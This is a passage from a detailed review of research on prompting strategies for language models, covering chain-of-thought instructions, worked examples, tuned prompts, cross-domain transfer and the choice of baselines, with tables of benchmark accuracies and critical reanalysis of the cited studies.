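Two other features of the study affect how far its averages can be trusted. Each pairing of model and dataset counts equally, so two small datasets, AIME 2025 with 30 questions and a physics set with 45, together supply a fifth of the observations. Preet and colleagues also used each technique's published template without tuning it, and they describe their results as lower bounds on what a tuned version could achieve. For example, the Self-Analogical template suggests that the invented problems involve different "failure modes", a phrase suited to industrial sensors, but they used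 it for medicine and mathematics too. Self-Analogical prompting still ranked first on models without reasoning, although its score depends heavily on which answer in a reply the extraction program reads.

None of the techniques supplied ready-made worked examples, so the study can't settle whether few-shot prompting helps a reasoning model.

### What does switching reasoning on add?

For most of the other configurations, Preet and colleagues varied the reasoning setting instead of the prompt. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini only the direct prompt and compared different limits on reasoning tokens. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote no reasoning when the setting was off, which allows a clean comparison. They left out an earlier GPT-5 model because it still reasoned on 18.2% of questions with the setting off. Switching to the medium limit of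 8,192 tokens raised GPT-5.4 from 61.20% to 73.94%, a gain of 12.74 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 68.11% to 70.22%, a gain of 2.10 points before rounding. The Claude test did not include the 779 questions of CURE-Bench, a medical dataset, which may explain a small part of the difference between the two gains.

Raising the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens mattered much less, adding between 0.48 and 2.10 points for the four models tested. Claude Sonnet 4 used an average of 406 reasoning tokens at the low setting and scored the same as it had with none. At the medium setting, the models used only 7% to 20% of the tokens allowed, so the limit rarely held them back.

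Preet and colleagues call prompting a minor lever compared with reasoning. The GPT-5.4 result supports this, but Claude Sonnet 4 gained less from its reasoning mode than the eight other configurations gained on average from a CoT prompt. They also never gave GPT-5.4 a CoT prompt with its reasoning switched off, so their results don't show how many of the 12.74 points the prompt would have recovered. The results also don't show whether a CoT prompt helps a GPT-5, Claude or Gemini model that is already reasoning, because the finding of no gain comes from four openly available models, the two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI and the two Qwen3 models.

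### Do worked examples harm a reasoning model?

*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers feared few-shot CoT, one of the most reliable strategies of 2022, might make reasoning models worse. Two groups tested this in 2025, partly on the same models, and reached opposite conclusions.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, found that examples reduced accuracy. They tested models on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, with the answer options removed. They used three styles of example: a question with only its answer, a short solution written by a person, and a long solution by a reasoning model that included false starts and checks. With a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell with each added example in every style, and it fell most when the examples gave only answers. The table gives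 results for three other models, in percent.

| Model | No examples | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 44.5 | 41.2 | 32.7 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 51.8 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 56.2 | 53.7 | 50.1 |

To find out why, Xiong and colleagues turned each piece of reasoning into a graph. Another model grouped the text into steps and judged whether each step supported, contradicted or had no bearing on each later one. They then calculated, among other measures, the exploration density:

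exploration density = number of links / (number of steps × (number of steps − 1))

For Qwen3 32B, graph density was 0.188 without examples, 0.110 with short solutions and 0.069 with long ones. Across models and prompts, density had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy. The researchers infer that a model given examples imitates their straight path instead of exploring alternatives. However, the largest model had both the densest graphs and the highest accuracy, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between models.

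Ge and colleagues tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two from other developers on six sets of math problems. They compared a direct prompt with "Let's think step by step" and with five worked examples, and found that the two chain-of-thought prompts raised accuracy in 72% of cases. On AIME 2024, they also tried one to five examples and found that one was generally best. They report that a single example improved the 32-billion-parameter model by 467%.

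That figure is a relative change, the gain divided by the baseline. Accuracy rose 46.7 points, from 10.0% to 56.7%. Calculated the same way, the smallest model's rise from 3.3% to 13.3% is a 303% improvement. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the smallest model solved four instead of one. The table restates the results as the number of problems solved.

| Distilled model | Direct prompt | "Step by step" | One example | Five examples |
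|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen 7B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Qwen 14B | 2 | 4 | 11 | 10 |
| Qwen 32B | 3 | 4 | 17 | 13 |
| Llama 8B | 11 | 1 | not reported | 7 |

The gains for the two largest Qwen models are too big to dismiss, even in these plain numbers, but the baseline is oddly low. A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that solves three of 30 problems isn't working as its developer intended, since DeepSeek's own training had brought a larger model to 77.9% on the same contest.

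The direct prompt probably explains much of this. For the Qwen models, it consisted of the word "Question", the problem, and the word "Answer", which encourages an immediate answer. On the MATH benchmark, many replies contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. On AIME, however, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 414 phrases such as "Wait" per problem, which suggests that it often got stuck in a loop. With five examples in the prompt, the average fell to 2.6. The examples may therefore have restored orderly reasoning that a suitable template would have produced without them.

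The Llama model is a rough check because Ge and colleagues labelled its question and answer as user and assistant turns, which is closer to the format DeepSeek had used in training. It solved 11 problems with the direct prompt, by far the most of the five models. Adding five examples made it worse on AIME and on three of the other five datasets. It also lost the most in the tests by Xiong and colleagues, so the two studies agree on this model. Ge and colleagues left it out when they compared one to five examples and concluded that one works best.

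Both groups tested the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the choice of models can't account for the whole conflict. The model lost 3.3 points on GPQA when given short solutions but solved five times as many AIME problems when given five examples. The difference in subject may matter, but the weak baseline more likely explains a gain that large.

In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, Huang and Wang (2025) tested the full DeepSeek-R1, which the other two studies did not, and examples improved its accuracy considerably. The task was to sort 551 Amazon reviews into five classes from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive". Each example paired a review with its label and left the explanation blank. R1's accuracy was 76.77% with no examples, 81.13% with five, 91.29% with 30 and 82.58% with 50. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, rose from 71.32% to 86.57% with 40 examples.

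The peak is partly luck, because Huang and Wang used one set of examples of each size and chose the best size from the test results. But DeepSeek-R1 beat its zero-shot score at every size they tried. The examples probably helped because the difference between "Positive" and "Strongly Positive" depends on where the annotators drew the line, which a model can't work out by reasoning longer. The GPQA examples, by contrast, showed the model how to solve problems, which it had already learned to do.

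### Do the gains shrink from one generation of models to the next?

Many models without a separate reasoning mode now write out their steps on mathematics problems because their training included step-by-step solutions. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much prompting still helps three such models from 2024 on GSM8K. One, Mathstral, specialises in mathematics, and the other two are general-purpose. The table gives accuracy in percent. For prompts with examples, it shows the best result among several numbers of examples and ways of extracting the answer.

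| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Solved examples from GSM8K | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| The model's own step-by-step solutions as examples | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

The step-by-step instruction added only 2.3 points for Mathstral and Qwen2.5, but 14.1 for Llama. When Llama got only the question, it sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. In one reply it began with a wrong answer of 16 litres, reached the correct 15 partway through, then ended on the wrong answer. Sprague and colleagues measured a larger gain of 66.9 points for this model on the same benchmark, because their baseline told it to answer immediately. A gain can therefore seem to shrink over time when researchers have only switched to a baseline that lets the model reason.

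Examples from the dataset lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost ten points, while using its own solutions as examples left accuracy about the same as zero-shot. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the dataset examples distract the model, which has to imitate an unfamiliar style and format as well as solve the problem. They overstate the loss for Qwen2.5. Their text gives 83.4% as its best result with dataset examples, a loss of 5.2 points, but their results include 87.6%, a loss of only 1.0.

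Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, reached a similar conclusion with more models and on MATH as well as GSM8K. All their prompts, with or without examples, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so the comparison measured only what the examples added. They first found a scoring error in widely used evaluation software, which took the last number in a reply as the answer even when the boxed answer came earlier. The error made zero-shot prompts look worse than they were, because examples taught the model to end its reply with the answer.

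With corrected scoring, examples rarely helped the stronger models under any of several selection methods. Zero-shot prompts did best in most settings, and where examples did win on GSM8K, the margin was often around 0.2 points. Examples written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max generally beat the standard ones and occasionally beat the zero-shot prompt, as with Qwen2.5 72B on MATH. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, which suggests that the models made little use of the examples.

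After the correction, examples still helped older and weaker models, including Llama 2 7B, the first Qwen 7B and the recent but tiny Llama 3.2 1B. Qwen2.5 1.5B did best without any, so capability seems to matter more than size. In a model that can already produce good solutions, examples mostly standardise the format, and an instruction to put the answer in a box does that too.

The pattern is less clear in code generation. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of three families on 195 Python functions from real software projects. None of the six is a reasoning model. The few-shot prompt contained two input-output pairs showing what the function should do. Contrastive CoT combined a step-by-step instruction with two correct worked examples and two deliberately scrambled ones. The table gives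 the gains over a zero-shot prompt in percentage points, calculated from the number of functions that passed their tests and averaged over three runs.

| Model | Few-shot | CoT instruction | Contrastive CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4.3 | −0.5 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | −0.9 | +3.9 |
| Mistral 7B | +3.8 | +3.4 | +2.2 |
| Mistral Large | +4.8 | −1.5 | +5.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | −2.1 | −1.2 | −1.9 |
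| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.9 | −0.5 | +2.4 |

The few-shot gain shrank only in the GPT family, while contrastive CoT helped the newer model more in all three families. The plain CoT instruction helped only Mistral 7B. Rudyk and colleagues conclude that the effects of prompting techniques change differently across versions in each family, and that a strategy should be retested before it is used with a new version.

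The differences are small, since one function changes the score by half a point. Mistral Large is also much bigger than the older Mistral model, with 123 billion parameters against 7 billion, so size rather than generation could explain its results. For GPT-4o, Rudyk and colleagues found a few-shot gain of just over 1 point, while the original study they partly repeated had found a gain of 3.9 points on the same 195 functions. The gap between these two results for GPT-4o is almost as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

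Wang and colleagues, cited by Rudyk and colleagues, tested prompts for generating, translating and repairing code. GPT-4o still benefited from structured prompts, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini often did as well or better with a simple instruction.

A newer model can also replace techniques far more elaborate than few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting. In *What Survives the Next Model?*, Salsabil, Saha and colleagues (2026) took 35 techniques from a leading software engineering conference in 2026, many of which query a model repeatedly or combine it with other tools. For each technique, they had a language model write a single prompt based on the paper, including a few examples, and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than the model the technique originally used. The single prompt outperformed 13 to 22 of the 35 techniques (37% to 63%). Techniques that write or repair code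 were the easiest to replace.

The comparison changes the model and the technique together, so it can't show whether the original technique would still help the newer model. It is also incomplete, because a budget of $15 per paper covered the full dataset for only 15 of the 35 papers. Salsabil and colleagues expect techniques to keep their value when they give a model something it can't produce alone, such as the output of a symbolic tool or better-organised information about the program.

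## Does a prompt that works in one domain work in another?

Someone who has found a good prompt for arithmetic word problems may want to use it for insurance claims or medical questions. The hope is that its gain will transfer, meaning that it will appear again on the new task. Three different things could carry over:

- The wording: the same text, unchanged, also helps in the new domain.
- The strategy: the same kind of change helps once somebody rewrites its content, for example by replacing worked arithmetic examples with worked insurance claims.
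- The ranking: the strategy that beats the others in one domain also beats them in the next.

Prompting strategies can transfer to a new domain even when their ranking doesn't. Suppose few-shot prompting gains 8 points over zero-shot on arithmetic and 2 on insurance claims, while chain-of-thought prompting gains 5 and 6. Both strategies still beat zero-shot on claims, but a team that picked the better one on arithmetic would use the weaker one on claims. Saying that the whole ranking transfers is a stronger claim because the ranking includes zero-shot. If the order stays the same, every strategy that beat zero-shot in the old domain also beats it in the new one.

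### Four kinds of prompt on six datasets

Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, tested the strategy and the ranking together. They gave GPT-4o mini 200 questions from each of six datasets and compared four methods:

- Zero-shot: an instruction for the task that also fixes the form of the answer.
- Few-shot: the same instruction with 100, 200 or 300 solved examples, identical for every question.
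- Retrieved examples: for each question, a search program picks the five most similar examples from a pool of 100, 200 or 300.
- Optimised prompt: no examples, but GPT-4o mini rewrites the instruction. It sees the questions it got wrong on half of a set of 100, 200 or 300, proposes new versions, and keeps whichever does best on the other half, for up to three rounds.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Where a method has three sizes, it shows the lowest and highest result.

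| Dataset | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Retrieved examples | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary arithmetic | 54.5 | 58.5–62.5 | 60.5–66.0 | 51.5–56.0 |
| Logical fallacies | 78.0 | 80.0–85.0 | 79.0–85.5 | 75.0–77.5 |
| Navigate (following directions) | 66.5 | 69.5–71.5 | 64.0–68.0 | 66.0–69.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 90.0 | 88.0–88.5 | 87.5–89.5 | 87.5–89.5 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 77.5 | 77.0–78.0 | 74.5–78.5 | 78.0–79.0 |
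| Fact checking | 80.5 | 81.5–86.5 | 84.5–86.5 | 79.5–81.5 |
| Average | 74.5 | 76.9–77.8 | 75.8–78.3 | 74.0–74.3 |

The four methods' averages lie within 4.3 points of each other, and each method did best on at least one task. Retrieved examples did best on arithmetic and fallacies, few-shot on Navigate, zero-shot on BoolQ, and the optimised prompt on Social IQA. Few-shot and retrieved examples tied on fact checking. Preet and colleagues likewise found no technique that did best on all ten of their datasets.

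Krazius and colleagues used an exact McNemar test to check whether the best configuration on each dataset beat the runner-up by more than chance. The test counts only the questions that one prompt got right and the other got wrong, and gives the probability that a fair coin would split them at least that unevenly. None of the eight comparisons was significant. The closest was on Navigate, where 300 fixed examples beat 100 by four questions (p = 0.219). That p-value implies that exactly one of the two prompts was right on only six questions, five for 300 examples and one for 100, since 2 × (6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 0.219.

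The test therefore doesn't justify naming a best method on these datasets, but it doesn't show that the methods are equivalent either. The top two scorers were often the same method at different sizes. On arithmetic, for instance, the test compared a pool of 300 examples with a pool of 200, and the two scored one question apart. The gap between the best example prompt and the zero-shot prompt on arithmetic was much larger, at 23 questions, and would be hard to put down to chance even after allowing for the choice among several configurations. All six prompts with examples also beat zero-shot on fallacies and fact checking. On BoolQ, all six scored one to five questions below zero-shot, which could easily be chance. Each BoolQ question comes with the passage that answers it, so examples have little to add.

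The study tested only one small model, and with 200 questions, an accuracy near 78% is uncertain by about 6 points either way. Its smallest few-shot prompt had 100 examples, while most models in earlier studies did best with 20 or fewer, so few-shot prompting may look weaker here than it is. The prompts also generally asked for only the answer. Examples raised accuracy on arithmetic by up to 11.5 points, but the same model would probably gain much more from writing out its steps, as it did on MATH in Sprague and colleagues' study.

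### Reusing an instruction to reason

An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" is the easiest wording to reuse because it mentions no particular subject. *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit et al., 2024) tested nine such wordings in early 2023 on six models, from OpenAI's davinci-002 to GPT-4, using 33 questions from each of six datasets. It compared each wording with a baseline prompt that contained only the question and the answer options. The score was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for answers no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement with the correct answers, so datasets with different numbers of options can be combined. The table gives averages over the six models for the baseline and three of the wordings: Kojima and colleagues' "Let's think step by step", a longer sentence found by automatic search, and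 an instruction to rephrase the question first.

| Dataset | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Discovered sentence | Rephrase first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| StrategyQA | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| WorldTree (school science) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
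| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| All six | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Hebenstreit et al. conclude that the gains from CoT hold up across models and datasets. This fits the results for GPT-4, which scored 0.71 with the question alone and between 0.74 and 0.83 with the nine CoT wordings. It fits Flan-T5, a Google model, less well, because eight of the nine wordings lowered its score. Averaged over all the models, the wordings in the table gained only 0.02 to 0.05, and two of the nine did no better than the question alone.

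The best wording also changed from dataset to dataset, but most of these differences are smaller than the margin of error, which is roughly 0.05 to 0.15 on a single dataset. StrategyQA is the clearest exception, though its baseline may be low because some replies had no readable answer, as happened with Kojima and colleagues' baseline. Preet and colleagues later found that five ways of asking for reasoning helped about equally, which fits these results. A general instruction can move to another domain without much harm, but there's little point in carrying over the exact wording that scored best.

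The ranking of strategies changes much more sharply across tasks when the strategies differ in how much the model writes. *EffiReason-Bench* (2025) compares ordinary CoT with other methods, including CoD, which tells the model to keep its reasoning very short. With Qwen2.5 7B on CommonsenseQA, CoD scored 82.5% against 80.0% for CoT and cut the average reply from 286 tokens to 8. On MATH-500, the same model scored 14.8% with CoD and 75.0% with CoT. Choosing a method by its commonsense score would therefore have given much worse results in mathematics. The reversal follows the divide between symbolic and other tasks.

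### Do worked examples extend to larger problems?

Worked examples contain much more content than an instruction, so they should be more useful within their domain. If a model learns a procedure from them, it should be able to apply that procedure to bigger problems of the same kind. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this on Blocksworld, a standard problem in automated planning. Given a description of some blocks, the model has to list the moves that arrange them into a given stack. A program carries out the plan and checks every move, so a single illegal move makes the answer wrong.

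They wrote worked examples at several levels of generality. In one set, they justified each move by stating what was true before and after it, a format that suits any planning problem. Another set showed how to solve any Blocksworld problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required stacks. The most specific set in the comparison covered only problems in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack. The table gives percent accuracy on 261 problems of that easy type.

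| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Examples for any planning problem | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Examples for any Blocksworld problem | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Examples for single stacks from the table | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that CoT helps only when the examples are very specific to the type of problem, but their results support a milder claim. The general instruction and the examples meant to cover any planning problem were useless. But the examples meant to cover any Blocksworld problem kept most of the gain for both GPT-4 models, and with Claude 3 Opus they did better than the more specific ones.

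Stack size was a bigger obstacle. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, while the test problems had up to 20. Accuracy dropped steeply with every prompt as the stacks grew, although the procedure stays the same. An ordinary planning program solved every problem.

A falling curve doesn't by itself prove that the model failed to learn the procedure. Building a stack of n blocks from the table takes 2(n − 1) moves, a pick-up and a placement for every block but the bottom one. A model that knew the method and got each move right 97% of the time would complete 89% of the three-block plans (0.97⁴) but only 31% of the 20-block plans (0.97³⁸).

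Stechly and colleagues checked this explanation on another task, simplifying arithmetic expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit. GPT-4 Turbo and four other models correctly answered all 118 one-step calculations that can occur in these expressions, yet CoT still failed on long expressions. The researchers therefore rule out accumulating errors and attribute the failures to the models not learning the algorithm from examples. But a model can also miscopy the expression or pick the wrong brackets, and testing one-step calculations in isolation can't detect those errors.

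Stechly and colleagues tested longer versions of two puzzles from Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper, with very different results. In the coin puzzle, the model reads who flips a coin and who doesn't, then says whether it is still heads up. Given Wei and colleagues' examples, which involve at most four flips, GPT-4 Turbo was perfect up to four steps, and its accuracy first fell below 90% at 31 steps. In the other puzzle, which asks for the last letters of a list of words joined together, performance fell to the level of direct prompting as the lists grew. The replies still tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues take this as a sign that the examples teach a style of reply instead of a procedure.

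Averaged over all lengths, examples raised accuracy at joining last letters from 10.0% to 51.1%, but at joining last vowels only from 5.8% to 27.0%. The prompt *Let's think step by step* reached 52.5% on last letters, about the same as the examples, so the handwritten examples weren't needed for the gain even on the original task.

*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the Game of 24, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers. With worked examples in the prompt, the models' replies matched the examples in style but often failed to reach a solution. One explanation in the paper is that a worked example shows only the steps that lead to the answer, while such puzzles require trying an approach, giving it up and trying another. Reasoning models do this by default, and neither study tested them, so current models may be able to handle larger problems.

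### Examples borrowed from another task

Sometimes the only solved examples available come from a different task. In *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024) put one such example before each question, along with a short definition of each task. They paired ten source tasks with five target tasks and chose the source example closest in meaning to the question. Averaged over the 50 pairs, accuracy more than doubled for Llama 2 7B (a rise of 107%), but rose by 18.6% for the 13B version and only 3.2% for GPT-3.5.

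These are relative changes. In percentage points, the gains are about 20, 9 and 2, and much of the largest one probably comes from the format of the replies. Without an example, Llama 2 7B scored 4.2% on MedMCQA. Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options, so most of the model's replies can't have contained a readable answer. With a borrowed example it scored between 23.0% and 33.0%, which is still close to guessing, so the example taught the model to reply with an option but taught it hardly any medicine.

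GPT-3.5's small average gain comes entirely from one target, classifying financial news by sentiment, where its score rose from 57.5% to an average of 73.4%. On the other four targets, the average change was between +0.1 and −2.0 points.

A borrowed example can also teach the wrong format. An example of labelling parts of speech cut Llama 2 13B's accuracy on the financial sentences from 65.4% to 2.2%. Chatterjee and colleagues observed that models tend to copy the source task's labels. The choice of example mattered a great deal too. When they picked a CommonsenseQA example at random instead of by similarity, Llama 2 7B scored 0% on four of the five target tasks.

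The more recent *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on six reasoning datasets. Its zero-shot prompt already asked for brief step-by-step reasoning and a final answer on its own line, so any gain from borrowed examples had to come from something other than the format. The largest gains were on LogicalDeduction, a set of puzzles about the order of objects. The table shows the gain over the zero-shot prompt, in percentage points, for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with examples selected from other datasets through a search by meaning.

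| Source of the examples | 4 billion parameters | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA (artificial deductions) | +2.0 | +5.7 | +10.3 |
| FOLIO (first-order logic) | −2.3 | +4.7 | +8.3 |
| ProofWriter (deductions from rules) | +0.3 | +5.3 | +12.3 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | +0.3 | +2.0 | +8.3 |

Larger models benefited more, and poorly matched examples easily hurt the smallest. When the search matched words instead of meanings, examples from ProntoQA lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the same puzzles by 19.7 points. With GSM8K as the target, examples from logic tasks always made the smallest model slightly worse and changed the largest model's score by at most half a point.

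Some of the other gains are less reliable than they look. Subtracting each gain from its score gives the zero-shot accuracy it was measured against, which should be the same for every source of examples. For the largest model on AR-LSAT, a set of law-school admission questions, this baseline is 34.8% with FOLIO examples and about 40% with the others. FOLIO's best gain there, 6.1 points, would shrink to about one point against the higher baseline. On the LogicalDeduction puzzles, the baselines agree to within a point for the two larger models, so their gains are more reliable. For the smallest model, the baselines range from 56.3% to 62.7%, a spread larger than any of its gains or losses in the table.

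Liu, Li and colleagues think the examples help by showing reasoning with the right structure. They had another model classify the structure of the reasoning in the borrowed examples and in the questions those examples had corrected. But they looked only at answers that changed from wrong to right. Without the answers that changed from right to wrong, we can't tell whether a matching structure makes success more likely. Arithmetic problems also helped on ordering puzzles almost as much as logic problems did, which suggests that the examples conveyed something more general, such as how carefully to work.

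Performance seems more stable when the examples come from a task similar to the target. *EffiReason-Bench* reports steadier results when examples from MATH-500 were used on GSM8K than when examples from logic questions were used on commonsense ones. Ordinary CoT examples transferred best. With a method that compresses the reasoning into a sketch, accuracy on commonsense questions fell sharply as the number of mathematics examples increased.

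### Prompts that a program has tuned

Automatic optimisation writes a prompt by trial and error on one set of tasks, so the prompt may fit those tasks too closely. *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning* (Choi, Baek and Hwang, 2025) tries to avoid this by optimising the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request, over several tasks at once. An inner loop improves the user's instruction for each task. An outer loop then collects mistakes from all the tasks, has a model propose new system prompts, and keeps those that do best across the whole set.

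When run unchanged on 14 tasks that were not used in the optimisation, a prompt tuned across five domains averaged 41.4, compared with 32.2 for a default system prompt and 33.2 for a plain CoT system prompt. The wording clearly transferred, but the gains were uneven. Three sets of product reviews, on which scores rose by 24 to 32 points, account for nearly two-thirds of the total improvement. Without them, the average gain is about 4 points. On two question-answering tasks, the tuned prompt lowered the scores from 15.1 to 9.5 and from 11.6 to 7.7. Prompts tuned only on tasks from the same domain as the target did better, averaging 44.5 across the 14 tasks, and improved on the default for both question-answering tasks.

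*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tests a tuned program on three new classification datasets. The program builds the prompt for each question from a store of labelled examples, and an optimiser had tuned it on medical diagnoses, criminal charges and chemical reactions. On the criminal charges, it raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B by 25.1 points over a plain few-shot program. It brought small gains on two of the three new datasets.

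They also let the model try each question 64 times and counted the questions it got right at least once. This measures how many questions the model can solve even occasionally, since a model with a 10% chance per attempt almost always succeeds at least once in 64 attempts. By this count, the tuned program did worse than plain few-shot prompting on all three new datasets.

Prompts transfer better between closely related tasks. *SkillOpt* (2026) reports that instructions tuned on one mathematics benchmark also helped on another with different answer formats, though less than on the original. Even within one environment, a prompt may transfer from one task to another but not the reverse. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026), prompts tuned on complicated game tasks worked well on others because they included navigation advice that every task needs.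 Prompts tuned on simply opening something didn't transfer, and no other task's prompt helped much with placing one object beside another.

*VERSE* (2026) uses an optimiser to tune a coding agent's set-up, including its instructions and tools, on one of two benchmarks. One grades changes to a code repository with hidden tests, and the other checks the final state of a computer. A set-up tuned on one benchmark could do worse than a blank one on the other, because it contained conventions and fixes for failures that no longer occurred. One or two more rounds of tuning only brought it back to about the blank level. The optimiser's own method, meaning its notes and tools for diagnosing failures, did transfer.

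Moving a prompt to another model for the same task has similarly mixed results. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that a prompt tuned for a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%, but that the benefit depended on the pair of models.

### Which of the three claims holds?

The strategy is the most likely of the three to carry over, as long as the new task is hard for the same reason as the old one. Fresh examples helped GPT-4o mini with arithmetic, fallacies and fact checking, which are quite different subjects, but had no measurable effect on questions whose answers were in an accompanying passage. Similar subject matter is a poor guide here, since arithmetic examples helped with ordering puzzles, while an example of one language task badly hurt performance on another.

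The less specific a prompt's wording is to its original task, the better it transfers to others. General instructions to reason transfer without doing harm but bring small gains, and a system prompt tuned across many domains can do considerably better. Wording that spells out one task's procedure or format works on similar tasks but can hurt performance on others.

The claim that the ranking of prompting strategies transfers between domains has the least support. Much of the evidence against it consists of differences too small to distinguish from noise, so many domains may have no true ranking. But where the differences are large, the ranking can reverse completely, as it does for full and shortened reasoning on mathematics and commonsense questions. A team moving to a new domain can therefore reuse the general strategy, but it has to write new examples and test them there against a zero-shot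 prompt.

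## What should a prompt strategy be compared with?

Given a zero-shot prompt, one model may answer with a single number and another with half a page of working. The gain from a strategy depends heavily on which of these it replaces. The default, requested and forced baselines allow different amounts of working, so gains over them mean different things.

| Baseline | What the evaluator does | What a gain over it measures |
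|---|---|---|
| Default | Gives the question and leaves the settings alone | What a user gets by adding the strategy to an ordinary request |
| Requested | Asks for only the final answer, but lets the model write more | What the strategy adds for a user who has asked for short answers |
| Forced | Writes the opening of the answer and stops the model a few words later | What the strategy adds to a model with almost no room for written reasoning |

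Even a forced baseline removes only written reasoning. The model can still compute silently in its layers before it produces the answer.

The choice of baseline can change which model seems to benefit more from chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. Suppose model A gets 30% of questions right with forced answers and 90% with CoT, while model B gets 40% and 80%. Against the forced baseline, A gains 60 points and B gains 40. If the evaluator instead asks both models for only the final answer, B complies and still scores 40%, but A writes out its working on 80% of the questions anyway and scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78%. A's gain falls to 12 points and B's stays at 40, so B now seems to benefit more, although neither model's CoT accuracy has changed.

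### How often do models reason when told not to?

Ariel and colleagues checked 20 published comparisons, and in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer. They measured how much that matters in a November 2026 experiment on 36 models: 29 that anyone can download, with up to 35 billion parameters; six larger ones; and Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship from Alibaba, run with its reasoning mode off.

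The models answered the same questions in three ways. The CoT prompt included "Let's think step by step". The requested baseline asked for the final answer without any working. For the forced baseline, the researchers began the model's reply with the command that opens a box around the answer, then let the model add at most 16 tokens. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard. After analysing those results, the researchers tested their findings on a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. They drew 24 templates at random for each benchmark and averaged each model's gain over them.

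A requested answer counted as long if it ran past 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline. The share of long answers, w, averaged 43% across the 29 models on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, it ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

Length is only a rough sign of reasoning, so Ariel and colleagues also had a language model read 2,525 of the requested answers. At most 1% of the short answers contained a step towards the answer, compared with 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text such as a restatement of the question, so w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons.

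Asking for a bare answer can work. Sprague and colleagues found that direct answers almost always began within the first 60 characters of the reply. But the result depends on the wording of the request. In Ariel and colleagues' test on GSM8K, every reply was long when the prompt gave no instruction about working, and a third were still long when it said "Do not show any working under any circumstances". In all the models whose w changed much between wordings, requested accuracy rose with w, while forced accuracy hardly changed.

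Models also reasoned more often on harder questions. On both mathematics benchmarks, each 10-point rise in a question's difficulty, measured by how often the other models' forced answers were wrong, raised the odds of a long answer by about 11%. A requested baseline therefore tends to include reasoning on the questions where a model needs it most.

### Which model gains more?

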